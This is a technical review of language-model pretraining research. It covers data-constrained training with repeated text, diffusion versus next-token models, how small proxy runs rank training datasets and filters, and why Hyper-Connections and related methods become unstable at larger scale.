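All the losses except the first are extrapolations, and the last is extrapolated twice, first to unlimited ensembles and then to unlimited model size. But the models that Kim and colleagues actually trained also made better use of their text. Their best single model did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much. The best ensemble also beat the best model from the standard recipe by about 9% on average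 across three simple tests.

A single small model can keep much of the benefit. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of generated and real text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model they trained directly. Even text generated by a single model helped. The model that generated it had a loss of 3.71, while a new model trained on both the generated and real text reached 3.44. Training on the generated text alone gave a loss of 4.07.

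### Why the saving may not carry over to the frontier

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The floors for all three main recipes fell at nearly the same rate as text increased, so they predict that the fivefold saving will continue with larger collections. This prediction assumes unlimited compute, so it applies to a developer who can keep making models larger and adding more of them until neither improves the results.

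Frontier developers are far from that point. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the corrected Chinchilla formula recommends about 16 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues trained their largest model on 200 million tokens. Keeping the same ratio of parameters to tokens and the same eight passes at 16 trillion tokens would require 112 trillion parameters and about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is more than 800 times the compute of the frontier run, and an ensemble would need several times more.

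Training the largest single model took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The same compute could train a 300-million-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens of fresh text. A developer who can get that much text has little reason to train repeatedly on 200 million tokens instead.

Weight decay is still useful in single-pass training because it controls how quickly updates rotate a model's weight matrices. But the coefficient that works best for this does not necessarily prevent memorization.

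### Dropout and the move to web text

Dropout was standard when researchers tested language models on small collections such as Penn Treebank, which has about a million words. But the LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained on web text did better without dropout, because it trained on each piece of text only once. They tuned the learning rate separately with and without dropout, so a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

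Transformer developers had gradually reached the same conclusion. Dropout rates fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and the 2023 LLaMA report did not mention dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) was the first thorough test of this change in single-pass training.

Researchers trained BERT, which fills in missing words, on 10 billion tokens, and two models that predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on another large collection. They compared no dropout with rates of 0.1 and 0.3. The models without dropout had lower loss and scored higher on grammar and question answering, but only marginally higher on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Higher dropout rates did more harm. Applying dropout only during the first 35% of training, as earlier work had recommended, also made the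 models worse than using none.

These results cover models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how the effect changes with scale. Larger models overfit more easily, but they also usually train on more text. If that text is not repeated, dropout has little memorization to prevent but still interferes with learning at every step.

### Diffusion models and repeated text

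Scarce text can also change which kind of language model looks best. Most current models predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead starts with every token hidden, or masked, and fills in the passage over several rounds. In training, the computer hides a randomly chosen share of each passage's tokens, and the model learns to recover them from the visible tokens on both sides. A passage of L tokens has 2^L possible masks, so the model rarely sees the same masked passage twice, even after hundreds of passes over the data.

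Earlier studies cited by Prabhudesai and colleagues found that diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as next-token models when trained on fresh text. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on repeated text, making up to 800 passes over 25 to 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500.

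They also fitted a formula for the crossover, the compute above which diffusion does better. It is about 192 × U^2.174 FLOP for U unique tokens:

| Unique tokens | Compute at the crossover (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 billion | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 16 trillion | about 10³¹ |

A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP would thus prefer diffusion only if it had fewer than about 80 billion unique tokens. This estimate extrapolates very far from datasets of at most 100 million tokens, but frontier developers have so much more than 80 billion tokens that even a large error would not change the conclusion.

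The crossover point is uncertain even at small scale. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens each, including repeats, with between 0.5 and 96 billion unique tokens. Diffusion overtook next-token training in the runs with the least unique text but did not catch up before training ended in the runs with the most. With 1 billion unique tokens, the crossover came at less than 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, under a tenth of what the formula gives. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Ni and colleagues compared the test scores of equal-sized models, while the formula compares losses with each method at its best model size. They also found that larger models reached the crossover sooner and that better text delayed it.

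#### Did the next-token models have enough regularization?

Both studies used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found much too weak for next-token models on repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) repeated the comparison with stronger weight decay, using a 257-million-parameter model and 100 million unique tokens. The next-token model reached a loss of 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48.

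A difference of 0.06 does not prove that next-token training is better, because the diffusion model used a weight decay tuned for the next-token model, and its reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss. But the result suggests that much of diffusion's earlier lead came from a poorly regularized baseline. Similarly, many optimizers seemed much faster than AdamW because researchers had tuned AdamW badly.

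Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a similar conclusion using test scores. They trained models of about 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens:

| Training method | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Next-token, weight decay 0.1 | 46.83% |
| Next-token, with randomly masked input | 47.98% |
| Diffusion | 48.08% |
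| Next-token, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Next-token, 10% dropout in the feedforward layers | 51.30% |

Masking the input of a next-token model gave almost all the benefit of diffusion, so random masking seems to act as a kind of regularization. Ordinary dropout worked best, although it hurts in single-pass training.

Other dropout experiments were less favorable to next-token models. Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit, but they applied dropout only to attention, where Gao and colleagues also found little improvement in test scores. Ni and colleagues tried dropout rates from 10% to 90% and found that dropout helped next-token models but did not close the gap with diffusion models. Their models had only one unique token per parameter, compared with five for Gao and colleagues, so diffusion may keep an advantage when text is extremely scarce. Ni and colleagues also did not combine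 dropout with stronger weight decay, which might have narrowed the gap further.

Repetition also makes loss a less reliable measure. In Gao and colleagues' plain next-token run, validation loss began rising after about 28 passes, but test scores did not start falling until about 84. Ni and colleagues explain that a model can become overconfident, which raises its loss, while still getting better at ranking the right answer above the wrong ones. Researchers comparing methods on repeated text should therefore also check test scores.

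### If frontier developers run short of text

Kim and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. At the Chinchilla ratio, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so it would double every year. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection that developers may exhaust public human-written text by 2028.

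Suppose a developer has 16 trillion usable tokens, enough for one pass at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the supply stays about the same. If compute grows fourfold a year, it will increase a hundredfold in a little over three years. The Chinchilla formula would then recommend about 11 trillion parameters and 150 trillion training tokens, so the developer would have 1.5 unique tokens per parameter and need about ten passes over the data. Kim and colleagues' smallest model was trained under similar conditions, with 1.3 unique tokens per parameter and 16 passes, and its best weight decay was eight times the usual value.

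Frontier developers may not run short of training data as soon as expected. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so compute per run may be growing more slowly than older estimates suggest. Developers can also generate text to train on, and they often choose smaller models that are cheaper to run, which leaves more unique tokens per parameter.

Text is already scarce in some fields. Ni and colleagues treat 10 billion tokens as a realistic supply of good code for some programming languages, and strict quality filters can force developers to repeat text even where the raw supply is large. Kim and colleagues tested their methods by further training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating that text and combining eight models gave an average score of 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for ordinary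 training on the full 73 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay did not help, so advice for training from scratch may not apply to further training.

Data can also be scarce because they are expensive. *Practical Scaling Laws* shows how a developer can use a fitted formula to divide a budget between data and compute. As data become more expensive, the best plan uses fewer unique examples and more passes over them.

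### The ratios a proxy run should match

A proxy run can use far less text than a frontier run, but it should have about as many unique tokens per parameter and make about as many passes over them. When Kim and colleagues increased model size and unique text together, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of passes stayed near 16. Overfitting therefore seems to depend mainly on unique tokens per parameter and the number of passes, at least for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

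| Setting | Unique tokens per parameter | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, smallest model | 1.3 | 16 |
| Ni and colleagues, 1 billion unique tokens | 1 | 96 |
| Gao and colleagues | 5 | 120 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 40 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, BERT | about 90 | 1 |
| Chinchilla formula at 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 | 1 |
| The same text with 100 times the compute | 1.5 | 10 |

Matching the ratios may not be enough over a large range of scales. *Practical Scaling Laws* gives parameters and unique tokens separate exponents in its overfitting term, and if those exponents differ, overfitting will change with scale even at a fixed ratio. The crossover formula for diffusion shows how such a drift might look. Its exponent is 2.174, so the crossover comes at a multiple of Chinchilla-optimal compute for the available text that grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each tenfold increase in unique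 text. That multiple would stay constant if the exponent were exactly 2.

If the frontier run will use its text only once, the proxy should too. A proxy with 150 million parameters then needs about 3 billion fresh tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, or 24 billion if the developer plans to train at 8x Chinchilla. The 3-billion-token run takes only 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so even a small laboratory can avoid repeating text. If the frontier run will repeat its text, the proxy should repeat it too. Otherwise, the test would lead the developer to reject heavy weight decay and dropout, even though they help when text is repeated.

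## Why rankings of training data change with learning rate and run length

To choose training text, developers often train a small model on each candidate dataset, using the same settings each time. This can lead them to pick the wrong dataset, because one learning rate does not suit every dataset equally well. These tests also favor strict filters, because a short run ends before it uses up the best text.

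### How developers compare datasets

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers filter out pages that look useless, remove duplicates, and often mix the rest with other sources, such as code or scientific papers. Each combination of these choices is called a data recipe.

Identical settings seem to make the comparison fair. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, point out that developers normally tune the large model's hyperparameters for the dataset they have chosen. The best recipe is therefore the one with the lowest loss after tuning:

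best recipe = the D that minimizes [the lowest loss(D, λ) over all settings λ]

The usual test instead compares loss(D, λ₀) at a single setting λ₀.

Wang and colleagues built 23 recipes to see how often the two disagree. The recipes were ten mixtures of sources, three existing web datasets, six versions of a quality filter and four versions of duplicate removal. Their proxy models had 70 to 125 million parameters, and their main target models had 774 million and 1 billion. They tuned the target models separately for each recipe over a grid of learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay values. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

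### A slightly higher learning rate reverses the winner

One comparison involved DCLM-Baseline, a widely used set of filtered web pages. Its repetition filter drops a page if repeated five-word phrases make up more than 15% of the page's characters. A stricter version lowers that limit to 8% and makes similar reductions to the limits for longer phrases.

Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on each version at two similar learning rates, both reasonable choices. The original version gave a lower loss and better test scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better at the slightly higher one. They suspect that text with more repetition does best at lower learning rates.

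A larger model showed the same problem. In the six quality-filter recipes, between 50% and 100% of the pages were ones that a simple model of Wikipedia text could predict fairly well. The best learning rate rose with this share. At a rate of 0.003, the 70% recipe looked best, but after each recipe was tuned separately, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than that of the 50% recipe. At a loss of about 3, making up that difference would take roughly 1.4 times the compute. Runs with learning rates below 0.001 ranked the six recipes correctly.

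### Why the ranking depends on the learning rate

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals with a calculation for a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training text, g_val the gradient of the validation loss, and η the learning rate. For a plain gradient step of −ηg, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in validation loss:

Δ ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

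The first term measures alignment, or how far a step that helps on the training text also helps on the validation text. The second term, the curvature term, accounts for overshooting. In it, H is a matrix that describes how the slope of the validation loss changes as the parameters move. The curvature term grows with the square of the learning rate, while the alignment term grows in proportion to it.

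Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature (gᵀHg) of 200, while dataset B has an alignment of 0.9 and a curvature of 100. These made-up values give the following changes in loss:

| Learning rate | Dataset A | Dataset B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.00090 | −0.00085 | A |
| 0.002 | −0.00160 | −0.00160 | Equal |
| 0.003 | −0.00210 | −0.00225 | B |

The order reverses when the learning rate reaches twice the difference in alignment divided by the difference in curvature. If two datasets have nearly equal alignment, even a low learning rate can reverse their order. This may be why two versions of the same dataset were so easy to misrank. Small batches make the problem worse, because noise in the gradient adds to the curvature term.

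Real runs take thousands of steps and use AdamW, so the calculation is only a guide. To test it, Wang and colleagues added up the alignment terms over the first 2,000 training steps. They compared rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. At low learning rates, the alignment totals of small and large models had a rank correlation above 0.98. At some higher rates, the small models' losses had a correlation below 0.4 with the tuned large models' losses, but their alignment totals still had a correlation of about 0.88. The small runs therefore contained useful information about the datasets that was obscured in their final losses.

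### Ranking datasets with a tiny learning rate

The proposed remedy is to train the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Cutting the rate tenfold makes the curvature term ten times smaller relative to the alignment term. The models perform poorly because they learn so slowly, but the researcher needs them only to rank the datasets.

| Small model | Large model | Small model's learning rate | Rank correlation |
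|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million | Pythia, 1 billion | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ | Above 0.95 |
| Three models, 70–125 million | GPT-2, 774 million | Standard: 3 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³ | Below 0.75 |
| The same three models | GPT-2, 774 million | Below 10⁻⁴ | Above 0.92 |
| Pythia, 70 million, after 27% of its training | GPT-2, 774 million | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ | Above 0.95 |

The paper's introduction gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for the result in the first row, but a figure caption gives 10⁻⁶. Both are within the range Wang and colleagues recommend. The last row suggests researchers could also stop these runs early to save compute.

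When the small runs used standard learning rates and a developer took only their top few recipes to full scale, the best of those could have a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe overall. Changing the batch size or weight decay mattered much less. With low learning rates, the rank correlation stayed above 0.90 for every batch size and weight decay tested.

Wang and colleagues also proved a version of their claim for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and only the second is trained. If such a network is wide enough and its learning rate is low enough, it will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network. But the proof requires enough steps for training to nearly converge, and a language model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ stops long before that. The theorem therefore makes the remedy more plausible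 but does not show that it works for language models.

The experiments also cover a limited range of scales. At the Chinchilla ratio, training the billion-parameter model takes about 200 times the compute of the smallest proxy, whereas a frontier run takes about a million times the compute of many proxy runs. Training a proxy at a tiny learning rate also mainly measures how closely the training text resembles the validation text, so the ranking will be poor if the validation text is a poor sample of what the developer wants the model to do.

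### Small runs often choose the right data

Even with ordinary learning rates, small runs are much better than guessing at predicting which dataset will produce the better large model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. It measured how often a small model correctly predicted which of two datasets would give the better billion-parameter model, based on average scores on ten tests.

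Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each of these models used about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter one. Some of the errors probably involved datasets that performed almost equally, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference. Scores for the same large model had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points across seeds.

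Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws across several model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of a single size. Their decisions improved when they scored small models by the probability given to the correct answer instead of the number of correct answers. That probability can rise before a model starts choosing the correct answer. For several tests, including MMLU and two coding tests, scoring models this way predicted the better dataset more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the large model's compute.

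Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025) also found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that the predictions of small and large models generally correlate highly across choices of training data. Wang and colleagues report that the strength of this relationship varied somewhat with the test text or task.

The 80% figure is limited because Magnusson and colleagues adjusted the hyperparameters for model size but not for each dataset, even at 1 billion parameters. A dataset that happened to suit their settings could therefore win at both scales without being the best after tuning.

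### Why short runs favor strict filters

Strict filtering also leaves little text, a problem that better hyperparameters do not solve. A short run uses only part of that text, so it benefits from the higher quality without repeating any of it. A long run must repeat the selected pages, and each repetition helps less.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this effect in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and compared training on the full set with training on the 10% that a popular filter kept. After 128 million training examples, including repeats, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on the unfiltered set was better. By then, the filtered run had used each of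 its pairs about 35 times, and the unfiltered run had used each of its pairs three or four times.

Language model developers could face the same problem. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that the best 10% of Nemotron-CC, a collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, contains only 630 billion tokens, whereas developers typically train production models on more than 15 trillion. The table applies the earlier formula for repeated text, with R = 15, to a run of 15 trillion tokens:

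| Share of text kept | Unique tokens | Passes | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 trillion | 24 | 8.0 trillion |
| 30% | 1.9 trillion | 7.9 | 12.4 trillion |
| 100% | 6.3 trillion | 2.4 | 14.6 trillion |

With the strictest filter, repetition wastes almost half of the run. A proxy run on 3 billion tokens would not reveal this problem, because all three options supply far more text than that. But the table does not show which option is best, because the selected text is also more useful per token.

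### Larger models benefit from looser filters

The best filter can change with scale even when no text is repeated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ranked web pages by their similarity to questions from standard tests, then trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the text. Keeping 3% worked best below 10²¹ FLOP, and 10% worked best around 10²². The fitted curves predict that 30% would work best beyond 10²³ FLOP, although they were fitted to runs of at most 6 × 10²¹.

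The best percentage of data to keep was roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is training compute in FLOP. This formula reaches 100%, meaning no filtering, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the paper warns that the relationship may change as the share approaches 100%. The best share grew much more slowly when researchers trained a model of fixed size on more text. Model size itself therefore seems to matter, perhaps because larger models can learn more from varied, lower-quality pages.

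Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested what happens when training continues until the filtered text runs out. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The two strictest were RefinedWeb, which kept 13% of the sample, and DCLM-Baseline, which kept 2.1%. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered ones. For most of the filters, a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign that the unfiltered sample would overtake the filtered one.

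They then measured how long a billion-parameter model had to train on unfiltered text to beat the best loss it could reach on RefinedWeb text from the same sample:

| Unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Total training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion tokens | About 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion tokens | About 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

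With 15 times as much text available, unfiltered text needed about 150 times as much compute to overtake filtered text. Larger models reached this crossover in fewer passes over the text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that with all 240 trillion tokens in their Common Crawl collection, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP, ten thousand times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Filtering is therefore still useful at today's frontier, even if the best filter is looser than small runs suggest.

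To find out why low-quality text did so little harm, Mohri and colleagues added pages with the words in random order. These pages made the smallest model worse. But a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one, and in that case the model was still improving when training stopped. The researchers suggest that a large model can tell the two kinds of text apart and still learn from the shuffled pages which words tend to occur together, while a small model lacks the capacity to handle them separately.

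The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to the filtered text, because the weight decay values tested went only up to 0.5, while Kim and colleagues had needed 0.8 to 3.2 when text was scarce. At the billion-parameter model's peak learning rate, a weight decay of 0.5 makes the effect of a batch fade over about 400 steps, which is less than a third of a pass over the 670-million-token sample but more than two passes over its RefinedWeb portion. Stronger weight decay might have limited overfitting on the filtered text and delayed the crossover.

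### When repeating the best text works

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that strictly filtered data can remain the better choice even when it is repeated many times. They compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, which keeps about the best tenth of RefinedWeb. For the same total number of training tokens, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better test scores than one pass over RefinedWeb across a wide range of compute budgets.

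This result depended on increasing weight decay. In models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling weight decay raised the average score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. With the usual weight decay, training for a single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text gave a score of 0.550. Fang and colleagues recommend increasing weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. A researcher who used the same weight decay for every dataset could wrongly conclude that the strict filter had left too little text.

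These findings are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, who studied much heavier repetition. In their 10-billion-token sample, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb at 100 billion training tokens, or about 77 passes over the RefinedWeb portion. Fang and colleagues also expect that if text becomes much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb will beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

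### Duplicates that small samples hide

Small tests can also mislead developers about removing duplicates. If a page appears 20 times in a huge dataset, a small random sample will probably contain one copy or none. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a modest number of web files, but 83% of one built from 20 times as many files.

They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three samples of 138 billion tokens from the full dataset:

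| Sample | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 44.4 |
| Duplicates removed from the whole dataset before sampling | 41.7 |
| Groups of duplicates kept or dropped together, as common as in the full dataset | 34.1 |

A developer who compared only the first two samples would conclude that removing duplicates does harm. But a very long run on the full dataset would include many copies of the same pages, as the third sample did, and removing duplicates beat that sample by 7.6 points. Fang and colleagues explain that pages with many copies tend to be better than average, so a random sample favors good pages while including few copies of each.

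Run length may also change whether removing duplicates helps. In one comparison of 12-billion-parameter models, the original dataset scored 55.0 after one pass and the deduplicated version scored 53.3. After ten passes over smaller samples, the deduplicated version led by only 49.5 to 49.0, and the original still did better on MMLU. To test duplicate removal on a small budget, developers can sample whole groups of duplicates, so that the proxy model trains on repeated pages as often as the large model would.

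## Instabilities of Hyper-Connections and Muon that small runs missed

Some methods lower the loss in small training runs but make larger runs unstable. Hyper-Connections, which change how information passes between a model's layers, worked well in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the loss jumped when DeepSeek used them in a 27-billion-parameter model. Muon, an optimizer up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in careful small tests, caused no trouble in a 16-billion-parameter model, but in a larger one it pushed attention scores to levels at which training often fails. Training in 8-bit arithmetic has also failed, but only after hundreds of billions of tokens.

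In all three cases, the model multiplies learned quantities together, so modest growth in each can make the product huge. A small run's final loss does not show how close that product is to causing instability.

### From one stream to several

Each layer of a Transformer has two sublayers, one for attention and one feedforward network. Every token has a vector that passes through all of them, and each sublayer adds its output to this vector:

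x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l)

Here x_l is the vector before sublayer l, and F is the function the sublayer computes. This is called a residual connection. After many sublayers, the vector equals the original plus every sublayer's output so far, so information from early layers reaches later ones unchanged. The gradient also has a direct path back to the early layers, which makes it possible to train models with dozens of layers.

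In pre-norm models, which rescale the vector before each sublayer, neighboring layers often end up processing very similar vectors, so the later ones contribute less. Post-norm reduces this problem but weakens the gradient that reaches the early layers. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this trade-off by making the strengths of the connections trainable parameters.

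Their method replaces the single vector with n parallel ones, usually four, called streams:

X_(l+1) = H_l X_l + w_l × F(r_l X_l)

The rows of X_l are the n streams. The weights r_l combine the streams into one input for the sublayer, and the weights w_l determine how much of the output goes back into each stream. The n × n matrix H_l mixes the streams. In the version that worked best, all these weights vary from token to token. The sublayer still processes a single vector of ordinary width, so the method added only about 0.15% to the compute per token of a 7-billion-parameter model.

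### Results at up to 7 billion parameters

Zhu and colleagues trained each of their models on 500 billion tokens. Four streams lowered the loss on one test set from 2.811 to 2.781 at 1 billion parameters and from 2.581 to 2.559 at 7 billion. A single stream with learned weights did slightly worse than an ordinary model, and eight streams were hardly better than four. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active per token, learned 1.8 times as fast with hyper-connections.

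These runs were long enough to help rule out two rival methods, AltUp and ResiDual, which also widen the vector between layers. Both were ahead of the ordinary model early in training but later fell behind it.

Hyper-Connections also seemed to make training more stable. The loss of the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model spiked frequently, while the version with four streams had no spikes. A developer relying on these experiments would have expected fewer problems in a larger model. The 7-billion-parameter run used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, far more than a typical proxy run.

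### The loss surge in a 27-billion-parameter model

In December 2025, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek reported a different result in *mHC*. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 27 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active per token, on 262 billion tokens. Around step 12,000 of 50,000, the loss of the model with Hyper-Connections suddenly rose and its gradients became erratic.

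They traced the problem to the mixing matrices. Between sublayer l and a later sublayer L, the mixing multiplies the streams by

H_(L−1) × H_(L−2) × … × H_l

In an ordinary model, the corresponding product is always 1. Hyper-Connections start training in an equivalent state, but nothing keeps the matrices in that state. To measure the drift, Xie and colleagues defined the gain of the forward signal as the largest row sum of the product, in absolute value, and the gain of the gradient as the largest column sum. The gain peaked at about 3,000.

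Suppose, for example, that there are two streams, and each mixing matrix keeps all of a stream and adds 7% of the other. If the streams carry the same signal, each sublayer multiplies that signal by 1.07. The table shows how this gain compounds with depth, and the larger gain per sublayer that would produce a total gain of 3,000 in DeepSeek's model.

| Layers | Sublayers | Total gain at 1.07 per sublayer | Total gain at 1.143 per sublayer |
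|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (DeepSeek's 3-billion-parameter model) | 24 | 5 | 25 |
| 30 (DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model) | 60 | 58 | 3,000 |
| 60 | 120 | 3,400 | 9 million |

The same matrices that look harmless in a shallow model could therefore destabilize a deep one. The depth in the last row is close to that of frontier models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which both have 61 layers.

But depth alone does not explain why the earlier experiments went smoothly. The 7-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues trained had 32 layers, slightly more than DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model, and took about three times as much compute to train. Either the product of its mixing matrices must have amplified signals less, or the rest of the model must have tolerated more amplification. The two runs differed in architecture, data, batch size and learning rate, and no published experiment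 isolates the effects of these differences. A larger proxy would not necessarily have revealed the problem, but measuring the amplification in the 7-billion-parameter model would have shown how close it was to instability.

The surge did not ruin DeepSeek's run either. The model with Hyper-Connections finished training and beat the ordinary one on all eight tests, including MMLU, where it scored 63.0 against 59.0. The main argument for a fix is what a gain of 3,000 implies for deeper models and longer runs.

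### Mixing without amplification

Xie and colleagues kept the mixing but required each matrix to be doubly stochastic, with no negative entries and with every row and column summing to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot increase the largest value. In the two-stream example, the entries 1 and 0.07 would become about 0.935 and 0.065. The product of any number of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this limit holds at any depth.

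The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm produces such a matrix by making all the entries positive, then rescaling the columns and rows in turn until each sums to 1. It would need infinitely many repetitions to be exact. Xie and colleagues stopped after 20, and the largest gain across the whole model was about 1.6.

The constrained version, mHC, trained smoothly and ended with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's. It also beat the unconstrained version on seven of the eight tests. Its advantage over the ordinary model shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters.

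mHC added 6.7% to training time in DeepSeek's large models, even after the researchers had rewritten much of the underlying code. Most of this cost comes from moving four streams in and out of memory, which a count of FLOP leaves out. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, measured an overhead of about 27% in narrow models (1,024 numbers per vector) and 7% in wide ones (6,144). The extra work grows in proportion to width, while much of the model's other work grows with its square. A developer who timed mHC only in a small model would therefore overestimate its cost at frontier scale.

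### Whether mixing is worth keeping

DeepSeek has since used mHC in DeepSeek-V4, but Zhang and colleagues found in November 2026 that constrained mixing contributes almost nothing. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token, and changed one part of the design at a time:

| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss | Average score on five tests |
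|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |

When the read and write weights were learned, removing the constrained mixing raised the loss by only 0.001 and slightly improved test scores. Unconstrained mixing did help, but it brings back the risk of amplification.

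The last row is less informative than it looks, because the model it describes is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary one and so could not have done better. With fixed, equal weights, every sublayer reads the average of the streams, and a doubly stochastic matrix leaves that average unchanged.

The same reasoning weakens DeepSeek's original argument for keeping the mixing. Xie and colleagues found that mixing alone, with fixed read and write weights, provided 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from Hyper-Connections. But they measured this with unconstrained matrices, and the constraint that makes mixing safe also removes the way it helped in that test.

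At 30 billion parameters, models with constrained mixing and models with no mixing both reached a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for an ordinary model. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, this improvement is equivalent to training with about 1.26 times the compute. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the overhead by calculating the read and write weights for four sublayers at once. Their version, SimpleHC, reached the same loss and added only 2.4% to training time in their widest models.

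#### A stress test at 230 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues then tried to provoke instability by training 64-layer models with 230 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active per token, at ten times the usual learning rate. The mHC model's gradients spiked to about 1.9 million, and its loss spiked with them. The two versions without mixing stayed stable over the same 28,000 steps.

The recorded data suggest several causes. In one case, enormous values first appeared in the output of a feedforward sublayer in an early layer, before any mixing at that point. The mixing then made them larger because 20 rounds of rescaling had not brought every row sum to 1. One matrix had row sums of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and it increased the typical size of the values by 38%.

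The gradient had another source of trouble. Because the mixing matrix depends on the streams it mixes, a small change dX in the streams changes the result in two ways:

dY = H dX + (dH) X

A doubly stochastic H limits the first term but not the second, which can become large when X is large. In one recorded spike, the gradient through the path that included the second term was about nine times the gradient through the first. Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether this came from the mathematics or rounding errors.

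All three versions trained without serious trouble at 15 billion parameters, and mHC's gradients fluctuated slightly less there than those of the version that only removed mixing, so the experiment does not show that mHC is unsafe at normal settings. But the guarantee that made mHC attractive applies to a fixed, exact mixing matrix, and in a real training run the matrix changes and is only approximate.

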